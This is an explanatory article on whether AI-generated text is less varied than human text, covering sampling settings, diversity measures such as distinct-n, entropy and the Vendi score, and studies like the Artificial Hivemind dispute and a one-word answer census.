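# Diversity loss in AI-generated text, and whether it compounds over model generations

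## What is output diversity and how is it measured?

Output diversity is the degree to which the texts a language model generates differ from one another in words, sentence structure or ideas. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given passage, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People often ask chatbots for things that have no single right answer, such as a slogan, a plot, a metaphor or a name for a shop. If a model gives everyone nearly the same reply, many people end up using nearly the same slogan or plot.

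Researchers have raised three worries about diversity loss in AI-generated text. The first is that current models give a narrower range of answers to open questions than people would. The second is that text as a whole may be becoming less varied because models write, or help write, a growing share of it. The third is that the loss compounds, because developers train new models partly on text from older ones, so each round of training might start from a less varied sample than the one before. Each worry needs its own evidence, since a model can be narrow while the web stays varied, and the web can become less varied even if no model is trained on AI-generated text. All three rest on comparisons of diversity scores, so it matters what those scores measure.

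### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any passage it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the passage, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

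P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because the draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different answers. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the next word after "Time is a": *river* 0.50, *thief* 0.25, *weaver* 0.15, *train* 0.06 and *sandwich* 0.04. Two settings can change these probabilities before the draw.

Temperature, written t, rescales the raw scores u from which the model's probabilities come:

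pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At t = 1 the probabilities do not change. At t = 0.5 the probability of *river* rises to 0.73 and that of *sandwich* drops below 0.005. At t = 2 *river* falls to 0.35 and *sandwich* rises to about 0.10. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. With p = 0.9, the set here is *river*, *thief* and *weaver*. The probability of *river* becomes 0.56, and *train* and *sandwich* can no longer occur.

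Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The text fell into repetitive loops when they searched for the most probable continuation, and became incoherent when they sampled from the unaltered probabilities. They attributed the incoherence to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to derail a passage. Top-p prevents this incoherence but removes part of the tail, meaning the many rare words, styles and ideas that each make up a small share of a body of text. Because it excludes words by probability alone, it can remove original ideas as well as mistakes.

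Published diversity figures therefore describe a model together with its sampling settings. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a large study of similarity among models' answers, sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The later studies *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) kept those values to make their results comparable, although the second set only the temperature for Anthropic's models.

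### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI has released in full. In the first phase, Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then a shorter stage on long documents. This phase produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and does not reliably answer requests. To get metaphors from one, Fortier and colleagues had to supply the start of a sentence ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is …") and let the model finish it.

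Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In Olmo 3, as in many current models, it has three stages. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example requests and answers. Preference tuning trains it on better and worse answers to the same request, here using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then rewards correct answers, such as mathematical results that a program can check. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

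Studies of diversity loss often compare a base model with the assistant developers made from it, but the two are not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining, before post-training began. A modern base model has therefore already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text.

### Variety within a model, between models, between people and over generations

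The claim that AI text is less diverse can refer to several different comparisons. Within-model variety is the spread of one model's answers to the same question, and between-model variety is the difference among several models' answers to it. Jiang and colleagues measured both, with fifty answers per question from each model. Studies can also compare texts by human authors, who may write alone or with a model's help. Homogenisation then means that texts by different people become more alike. A further comparison is across generations, where a generation is one round of training a model and producing text from it. Each model learns from the output of earlier ones, and the question is whether variety falls from one generation to the next.

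These quantities can change independently. If ten models each always return a single metaphor, and each model's metaphor is different, no model has any variety of its own. Yet their pooled answers are as varied as those from ten models that each use all ten metaphors equally often. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat models like sites in ecology, where researchers report diversity within sites, among sites and over the whole region. Somebody who always uses the same assistant gets the within-model variety, while a website that collects text from everyone gets the pooled variety.

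Mode collapse and model collapse are easily confused. Mode collapse means that one trained model concentrates its output on a few answers. The term comes from work on image generators ("mode" in statistics means a peak in a distribution), and a model can show mode collapse without any training on AI text. Model collapse means a loss of variety or accuracy over successive models, each trained on the output of earlier ones, though researchers define it in different ways. Researchers can look for mode collapse in a single model in an afternoon, but evidence of model collapse requires at least two generations and some knowledge of what the later one trained on. A chatbot that compares time to a river eight times out of ten is at most showing mode collapse, and even that depends on how often people make the same comparison.

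### Measures that count words

The simplest measures look for repeated wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score of a set of texts is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

A score of 1 means that nothing repeats. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2024) adds up the ratios for n = 1 to n = 4, so the maximum score is 4.

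File compression offers a quicker route. A program such as gzip shortens a file by exploiting strings that occur more than once, so a repetitive collection shrinks more than a varied one:

compression ratio = size of the original text / size of the compressed text

A higher ratio means less diversity. It helps to check which size a paper puts on top of the fraction, since Shaib and colleagues put the compressed size on top when they describe the ratio in prose but use the version above in their formula and results. The ratio is quick to compute. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which measures how varied models' arguments for particular values are, chose it because methods that compare every pair of texts become impractically slow for a few hundred texts. Shaib and colleagues found that the ratio correlates strongly with most n-gram scores. They also replaced each word with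 its part of speech before compressing, to pick up repeated sentence patterns. On one set of news summaries, this variant separated human from model writing more often than any other score they tried.

These measures don't account for meaning. The answers "Time is a river" and "Our hours flow toward one sea" contain ten words with no repeats, so distinct-1 is 10/10 = 1. The answers "Time is a thief" and "Time is a weaver" contain eight words, of which five are different, so distinct-1 is 5/8 = 0.63. The first pair is more varied in wording but less varied in ideas, since both answers liken time to flowing water, while a thief and a weaver have little in common. Fortier and colleagues found the same pattern in real output, where an instruction-tuned model's answers to one open question read as paraphrases of one another.

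### Measures that count ideas

Counting ideas requires deciding which answers share one. This is fairly easy for metaphors about time, because one can label each answer by its vehicle, the thing it compares time to. Suppose ten answers to "Write a metaphor about time" consist of seven rivers, one thief, one weaver and one train. The shares pᵢ are then 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Simpson diversity is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares:

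1 − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.48

This is the probability that two answers differ in idea, if one draws them at random and puts the first back before drawing again. Shannon entropy weights the shares by their logarithms:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.94, and exp(H) = 2.56

The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would have the same entropy. The ten answers contain four ideas, but their effective number is about two and a half.

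Now suppose instead that five answers use a river and five a thief. Simpson diversity is 0.50, slightly higher than before, and the effective number is 2.00, clearly lower. The two measures disagree about which set is more varied. The reason is that squaring makes small shares almost vanish, so the thief, the weaver and the train hardly affect the Simpson figure. Ecologists put both measures into one family,

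D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where a low order q gives rare types more influence. For the set with seven rivers, q = 0 gives 4 (a plain count of ideas), q = 1 gives 2.56 as a limiting case, q = 2 gives 1.92, and a very large q approaches 1.43, which depends only on the river's share. Someone who fears the loss of rare ideas should look at low orders, and someone who fears the dominance of one idea should look at high orders or simply at the top share.

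Measuring diversity in real answers also requires deciding how to count those that offer several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers to the time prompt, fifty from each of 15 models, and had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, label the vehicles. A river appeared in 604 answers, or 80.5%, yet the effective number was 6.23. However, 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, offered several metaphors, and each metaphor counted towards the total. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was only 1.86. The larger effective number may matter to a user who wants a list to choose from, but it would be misleading to cite it as evidence that a model will give varied answers when asked for one metaphor.

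### Measures that use similarity

Labelling is slow and does not suit every task, since two business plans may share half an idea. The usual alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model, the encoder, computes to represent a text's meaning. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For n texts with embeddings x₁ to xₙ,

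mean pairwise similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

A higher mean similarity indicates less variety. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that such averages become less sensitive as variety increases. If a set contains equally common and wholly unrelated groups, average dissimilarity is about 0.50 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight, so each doubling of the number of groups raises it by less.

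Their own measure is an effective number that takes partial resemblance into account. One fills a table K with the similarity of every text to every other, with 1 for each text compared with itself, divides it by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which show how the variation divides among independent directions. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all texts are identical and n if all are completely dissimilar. When texts with the same idea have similarity 1 and all others 0, the eigenvalues are the share of texts expressing each idea, and the score equals exp(H). *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order. Small orders again respond more to rare items, while an infinite order responds most to duplicates.

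The result depends heavily on the similarity values used. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, and found a median of 0.70 to 0.72. The table below shows how values this high affect the small example, treating answers with the same idea as identical and giving answers with different ideas a similarity of 0.7.

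| Ten answers | Simpson diversity | exp(H) | Mean pairwise similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rivers | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Five rivers, five thieves | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
| Seven rivers, one thief, one weaver, one train | 0.48 | 2.56 | 0.84 | 1.70 |
| Ten different ideas | 0.90 | 10 | 0.70 | 3.24 |

Ten entirely different ideas get a Vendi score of 3.24 and a mean similarity of 0.70. Without the last row, a reader could easily mistake either number for a sign of collapse.

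Cosine is also an imprecise measure of whether a single pair of texts shares an idea. When Fortier and colleagues prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to complete the time metaphor, the river metaphors had a mean cosine of 0.69 with one another. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the same OpenAI encoder, found a slightly higher median for different ideas. The prompts and the lengths of the answers differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that any fixed cosine marks the point at which two texts share an idea.

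### What a valid comparison needs

A diversity score means little without a score from comparable texts written to the same prompt. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two answers to unrelated prompts have a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 because they share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any writer who stays on the subject will therefore look homogeneous next to random pairs. Jiang and colleagues say in a caption that their random-pair figure only gives a sense of scale and is not a matched baseline, but Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that study's similarity thresholds on related grounds.

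Showing that models are narrower than people also requires human answers to the same prompt. For example, people have long compared time to a river, a habit Schaeffer and colleagues trace back to Heraclitus. A model that constantly makes this comparison may have collapsed, or it may be reproducing human usage faithfully, and we can't tell which from its output alone. Human answers have become difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts with paid online participants, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and did not use the pilot as a baseline.

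The texts should also be equally long, a condition that is easy to overlook. For human-written news, Shaib and colleagues found compression ratios of 2.62 for articles, 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles, and 2.28 for reference summaries, which were shorter still. The longer texts had higher ratios and so looked less diverse, even though people wrote all of them. When the researchers cut all the summaries in their data to the length of the shortest, model-written summaries still looked less diverse than human ones by compression ratio, so length did not explain the whole difference.

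Embeddings have the same weakness. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, November 2026) re-examines an earlier finding of Liu's. Liu had compared two political forums on Reddit and concluded that conservative users' comments became more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, while liberal users' comments changed far less. Mean pairwise cosine for conservatives rose by 0.0081, measured with DeBERTa-v3, an encoder that was not trained to judge sentence similarity. Liu and Shu returned to the same 6.06 million comments, dated 2019 to 2025, and ran most of their tests on a sample of 915,225.

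In one test, Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, keeping authors and topics the same. The mean cosine similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the supposed break. In another test, they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. This removed all information about topic, politics and date but still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two camps. The apparent break arose because conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Similarity fell with length and then levelled off, which looked like a sudden rise against the earlier downward trend. When they measured similarity only among comments of similar length, the difference between the camps was no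 longer statistically distinguishable from zero with any of three encoders.

They found the reverse case on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where they examined 575,000 answers. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after November 2022. Answers there had also become longer, and the length placebo jumped by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations.

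The paper's title is broader than its evidence. With mpnet, an encoder built to compare sentences, the mean cosine stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 in the truncation test. With BGE, built for the same purpose, it went from 0.452 to 0.612, so using the right kind of encoder helps but doesn't guarantee a stable score. Liu and Shu also used their own judgement to rate 31 published studies for exposure to the problem. They rated half of the 12 studies that follow texts over time at medium risk or higher, but none of the 14 one-off comparisons that used sentence encoders or commercial embedding services. The finding bears mainly on claims that forums or the web have converged since ChatGPT, and much less on experiments that give many models the same prompt.

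In a randomised experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that short stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more alike than stories by writers without it. Liu and Shu re-encoded the 293 stories with three encoders, and the effect held under all three when they used plain cosine similarity. The effect reversed when they applied a common remedy for badly spread embeddings, which subtracts the average of all texts from each one and rescales each resulting vector to a standard length. The AI-assisted stories were closer to that average, so the subtraction left little of them, and the rescaling amplified the small remainder into noise. Liu and Shu therefore advise comparing texts of similar length, avoiding the rescaling step, and reporting the length placebo beside every trend. The placebo requires only the embeddings a study already has.

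## Is AI-generated text less varied than human text?

Most studies that give people and language models the same task find that the models' texts are less varied as a group. The size of the difference depends on how researchers measure variety and which people and models they compare. Studies that include a human baseline provide the strongest evidence.

### Essays, answers and comments

Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025), in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, compared college admissions essays by people with essays by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Across three preregistered studies with 2,200 essays in all, they measured what they call the diversity growth rate, which is how many new ideas each additional essay adds to a collection. For example, an essay about a lost chess final adds more to a collection with no essays about competition than to one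 that already has several. Each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the gap widened as the collection grew. Changing GPT-4's prompts and sampling settings did not close the gap.

Average pairwise similarity can't show that widening, because two essays from the same source have the same expected similarity whether the set holds ten essays or a thousand. An admissions office would see the same stories recur, while someone who reads only a handful of applications might notice nothing odd. The study covers only one kind of essay and one model, which newer models have long since replaced.

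In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written chats where most prompts have about three human answers. They had 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answer each prompt 50 times, producing 448,500 texts. The mean cosine similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people.

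The first of those figures compares one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that most people hear from many other people but consult the same assistant. Comparing different models with different people is a closer match, and it reduces the gap from 0.200 to 0.093. The models' answers were still more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, people's answers were more alike.

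Liu and Shu's findings about embeddings suggest that length could affect this comparison, since the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. Davey and colleagues therefore cut every text to its first 500 characters and embedded it again with a second encoder. With that encoder, the same-model gap was 0.134 for the cut texts and 0.143 for the full texts, so length explains very little of it. They report the comparison between different models only for full texts with the original encoder, so some of the 0.093 gap might still come from length.

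Incoherent output distorts the figures in the other direction, because strings of nonsense resemble each other less than sensible answers do. Very small models such as Gemma 3 270M produced nonsense in some languages. Of the 253 pairs of different models, 245 had a higher similarity than the human baseline, and the other eight all involved one of two tiny models whose non-English output was incoherent. The Basque result may have a similar cause. Across languages, the gap between models and people was larger where a model translated into the language well.

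Online comments are a harder test because people commenting on a video disagree, joke and go off topic. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used YouTube comments on news, pop culture and technology from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before chatbots could have written them. They had 35 models from nine providers write comments on about 7,500 videos, with lengths matched to the human comments. They report over 2 million human comments, but the three subject areas in their data summary add up to about 1.1 million.

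The experiment varied whether one model or several wrote the comments for a video, and whether the models received "aspects", short descriptions of ways to talk about the video, such as technical comparison or a fan in-joke. Comments from several models with aspects came closest to the human comments but were still less varied. For a trailer for the game PUBG, a single model wrote repeatedly about the trailer's quality and missed other themes, while several models with aspects also picked up the game's catchphrase "winner winner chicken dinner".

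Even in the best condition, the models' comments were less varied than people's, although the models worked from a summary of the real comments. Tripto and colleagues derived the aspects by clustering the real comments on each video. (In a separate test on newer videos, a language model wrote the aspects instead.) Like Davey and colleagues, they also found in a preliminary test that answers from different models were less alike than answers from one model. A website that used many models would therefore get more variety than one that used a single model, but less than it would get from people.

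### Creativity tests

Psychologists use the Divergent Association Task, a short standard test, to measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with ideas that differ from one another. It asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and the score reflects how far apart they are in meaning. Shen and Uzzi (2026) compared people and language models on this task in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, published in Nature Human Behaviour. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* that the comparison covered 9,198 people and 215,542 model answers.

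On average, people and models did about equally well. *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in the HKU Bulletin from Shen's university in Hong Kong, gives a mean of about 79 out of 100 for both, while Patel and colleagues describe people as slightly ahead. Human scores ranged from around 35 to 95, and model scores only from 70 to 85. People also outperformed the models at the top of the range, according to the abstract of the preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*.

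These scores measure the variety within a single list. If a thousand test-takers all wrote the same ten unrelated words, each would score highly, but the group would have used only ten words. The wider range of human scores shows only that people are uneven at the task, not that their lists differ more from one another. One of the researchers' robustness checks comes closer to measuring variety across lists. They drew 1,000 words at random from the human lists and 1,000 from the models', and found 577 different words in the human sample and 181 in the models', which gives distinct-1 scores of 0.58 and 0.18.

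In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, a separate study with the same task, GPT-4 outscored people on average, but the later GPT-4 Turbo put the word *ocean* into more than 90% of its lists. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that baselines with no creative ability outscored the models. A high score is therefore poor evidence of creativity in a machine, but the counts of repeated words don't depend on the score.

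Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, asked whether the narrowness is specific to particular models or common to models in general. They gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. They reported in the preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), that different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's did, even after they controlled for the structure of the answers. Switching to another assistant would then recover only part of the missing variety, which fits the multilingual results.

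### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim that models converge comes from a study that included no human answers. Jiang and colleagues selected 100 of the 26,070 open-ended queries they had gathered from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They drew 50 answers per query from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they cover in the main paper. The mean pairwise similarity of one model's answers to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the mean similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

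Jiang and colleagues called the combined effect the Artificial Hivemind. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two models gave the identical line "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which makes the match less surprising. But DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, also shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" when they described a line of iPhone cases. The main example was a plot of answers to the request for a metaphor about time, which Jiang and colleagues originally described as forming "just two primary clusters", one around a river and one around a weaver.

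Schaeffer and colleagues replied in September 2026, using new data as well as answers from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Their main objection is that answers to the same prompt often reach the 0.8 threshold even when their ideas differ, so a river metaphor and a thief metaphor can count as evidence of convergence. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, 20% of different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, and when a clustering algorithm sorted them, 32% did. By comparison, only about one in 2,000 pairs of answers to unrelated prompts reaches the threshold.

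This correction does not account for all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 under min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety. That is 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas under the first sorting method and 1.9 times the rate under the second. Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced the basic measurement. In their own set of 15 models, two answers from the same model to the same metaphor prompt had a mean similarity of 0.805. They dispute how much of this kind of similarity reflects shared ideas and how much comes from answering the same question in a similar format.

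They also questioned the use of time metaphors as the example. Before collecting any data, they chose twelve topics for metaphors, including time, love, silence, travel and the Internet. Metaphors about time were the most alike of the twelve when they compared answers from the same model, and the third most alike when they pooled answers across models. A reader who takes the time metaphors as typical will overestimate how repetitive the models are on other topics.

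Schaeffer and colleagues also found little support for the two clusters. The original plot reduced embeddings with hundreds of dimensions to two, and in their data two dimensions capture only 25% to 41% of the variation. When they labelled the original models' answers by content, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. They describe this as one dominant image with a long tail of rare ones. The distinction matters for remedies, because it is easier to elicit images a model occasionally produces than images it never produces. But it hardly makes the models look more varied, since a river in nine out of ten answers is a more extreme concentration than two clusters of similar size would have been. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data the river's share is lower, at 80.5%, but the prompt and the mix of companies differed, so the drop doesn't prove that models have improved.

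Another of the original measurements counts how many models produced the 50 most similar answers to each query. The average was about eight. The count would be one if the most similar answers always came from a single model, and about 22 if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote the answers. Nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 really different writers.

Jiang and colleagues have since softened their wording. In the current caption of the time plot, they describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", though they still refer to two primary visual clusters in the main text. They have also qualified the comparison with unrelated prompts and no longer present changes to training as the necessary remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues had objected to that claim on the grounds that rewording the prompt raised measured variety.

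The multilingual study by Davey and colleagues provides part of the human baseline that both sides lacked. It used the same encoder and sampling settings as Jiang and colleagues, and its human answers had a mean similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.11 for unrelated prompts. Very roughly, then, three quarters of the distance between 0.11 and the models' 0.857 would appear even if people had written everything. Jiang and colleagues were right that there is an effect, but the original comparison exaggerates it, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued. The three-quarters estimate is crude because the prompts, languages and answer lengths differ between the studies.

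Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a limitation in how they estimated the similarity of different ideas. They used text written by models, which may share habits of style. If the models do, the baseline of 0.70 to 0.72 is too high, and the true excess is larger than the correction suggests. The lower human figure is consistent with that, but people's shorter answers could explain it just as well.

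### One-word answers

Much of this dispute disappears if the answers are so short that a program can check whether they match. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name a tree, a tool, a cheese or a philosopher in one word. The first version, from July 2026, covered 31 prompts and 44 models. The third, from October, covers 96 prompts and 105 models from more than twenty laboratories, and most models answered each prompt eight times.

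*Oak* made up 95% of the answers when models were asked for a tree, *hammer* 95% for a tool and *rose* 92% for a flower. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. The remaining prompt asked for any word, and 46% of the answers were *serendipity*. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly agreed on the second choice too. For example, 91% of the answers to the condiment question other than *ketchup* were *mustard*.

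The one-word format could have forced this agreement, so Parikh repeated the questions without the length instruction and recorded the first answer each reply settled on. *Oak* was the answer in 95% of the free replies and 94% of the short ones. The format did affect names. The most common painter was *Picasso* in one-word replies and Vincent van Gogh when models could write at length. Small models don't explain the agreement either, since answers from the 87 models from major laboratories were slightly more uniform than those from the whole set.

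There are large differences between models all the same. Parikh scored each one by surprisal, which is

surprisal of an answer = −log₂(its share of all other models' answers)

with a small correction so that answers nobody else gave get a finite score. An answer that half the others give scores 1 bit, and one that an eighth of them give scores 3. The average per model ran from 1.00 bit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Some of the unusual models have settled but uncommon preferences, such as Claude Fable 5, which named *gouda* as its cheese eight times out of eight. Others mainly scatter their answers more widely when sampled, and lose most of their originality when they have to give their most probable answer.

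People also favour certain answers. Parikh compared the models with US undergraduates, using published norms from around 2004. The students had listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh used the first item on each list. Twenty categories overlapped with the census, and the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. *Oak* was the first tree listed by 31% of students. *Orange* was the first fruit listed by 14% of them, but it was only 3 of the models' 828 fruits.

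Counting all eight answers from each model mixes repetition by one model with agreement among several. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. These votes also bear on whether a model that keeps choosing the river is just reproducing a common human choice. Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that at least one student also gave. But the models' votes covered far fewer answers than the students' did, and the models' top answer matched the students' in only five of the 14 categories.

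Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain this either. Parikh calculated that a program choosing among the same answers in proportion to their frequency would pick the models' favourite 12% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the models.

The two groups are only loosely comparable, because the students wrote lists and the models gave one word. The students were also all young Americans at university, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers. Shared circumstances can narrow human answers too. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students named their own, while the models, which have no home country, gave a range of answers including Japan, France and Canada.

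### Words, grammar, ideas and facts

A single similarity score misses a lot in longer texts. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 separate measures in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They first asked eight annotators to rate 90 pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' data for overall similarity, and separately for similarity in meaning and in form. The embedding similarity of whole answers had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning and 0.140 with those for form, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Comparing answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the annotators rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

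Next they collected at least 30 answers to each of 279 prompts from each of 18 models, and compared three distances for every measure: between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. They combined these as

N = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

N is 1 if switching models adds no more variety than asking the same model again, and 0 if two models' answers to the same question differ as much as a random pair of answers.

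| Property compared | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Information, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Mix of parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| Overlap of word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

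Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. N exaggerates this contrast somewhat because it depends on the random pairs. The topic of a text largely fixes its overall meaning, so random pairs differ greatly in meaning and N is high. Topic has little influence on whether an answer opens with a friendly remark, so N is low for openings. The raw distances show that answers from two models differ in overall meaning about 1.7 times as much as two answers from one model, so the models are hardly interchangeable. Most of the 18 models were also small or mid-sized, and the study included no human texts, so it can't show how models differ from people.

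How varied the wording of AI-generated text is depends a lot on whether it comes from one model or many. Davey and colleagues compared the sets of four-character strings in each pair of answers, a method that needs no encoder. The average overlap was 0.275 for two answers from the same model and 0.133 for answers by two people, and cutting the texts to equal length hardly changed either figure. A single model therefore repeats its own phrasing more than people repeat each other's. Different models differ more in vocabulary and presentation, so a pool of their texts can look fairly varied on the surface.

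The evidence on grammar is more limited. Shaib and colleagues' result on sentence patterns comes from news summaries, a narrow genre. Qiu and colleagues found that models use fairly similar mixes of parts of speech, but two texts can have a similar mix of nouns and verbs and still use different sentence patterns.

The evidence that AI-generated text is less varied than human text is strongest for ideas, where the essay study and the census reach the same result without relying on a cosine threshold. More varied wording does not guarantee more varied ideas. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, found that the words in 372,793 applicants' personal statements became more varied after ChatGPT's release, while the ideas became less varied. That finding is about people's essays, not text that models wrote alone.

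Few studies measure the variety of facts in AI-generated text. In October 2025, Wright and colleagues tested 27 models for what they call epistemic diversity, the range of claims about the world in a model's answers. According to Parikh's summary, all 27 had a narrower range than a web search. A web search gathers pages by many authors, so this again compares one model with many people. Counting distinct claims also doesn't show whether the missing ones were worth keeping. Some of the variety on the web consists of mistakes, and a model that leaves those out improves on the search results, but one that drops a minority account of a disputed event loses something a reader might need.

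## Why do language models favour dominant forms?

The models in Parikh's census gave their favourite answers about five times as often as those words' frequency in ordinary text would predict. Some step between the training text and the finished answer must therefore concentrate probability on a few forms. The candidates are prediction training, instruction tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning and the sampling settings. Researchers mostly agree that a finished assistant's output is less varied than its base model's, but they disagree about which step is responsible and whether the base model already had the narrow preferences.

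### Prediction and sampling

A base model learns by adjusting its probabilities to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy. For a given passage,

cross-entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of cases in which the training text continues with token i, and qᵢ is the probability the model gives to that token. The sum is smallest when q equals p for every token. A perfect predictor would therefore be exactly as varied as its training text, and nothing in the objective itself favours common forms.

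Real models have limited size and few examples of rare patterns, so they make errors, and some errors increase the loss more than others. If a model gives a continuation half the probability it should have, that continuation's term in the sum grows by pᵢ ln 2, which is 0.35 for a continuation with a share of 50% and 0.007 for one with a share of 1%. Getting the common continuation right therefore reduces the loss much more. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) goes further in its review of earlier theory and likens standard loss functions to a filter that smooths away rare variation. That comparison fits squared error better than cross-entropy, because the best prediction under squared error is an average, while the best prediction under cross-entropy keeps every alternative at its true share.

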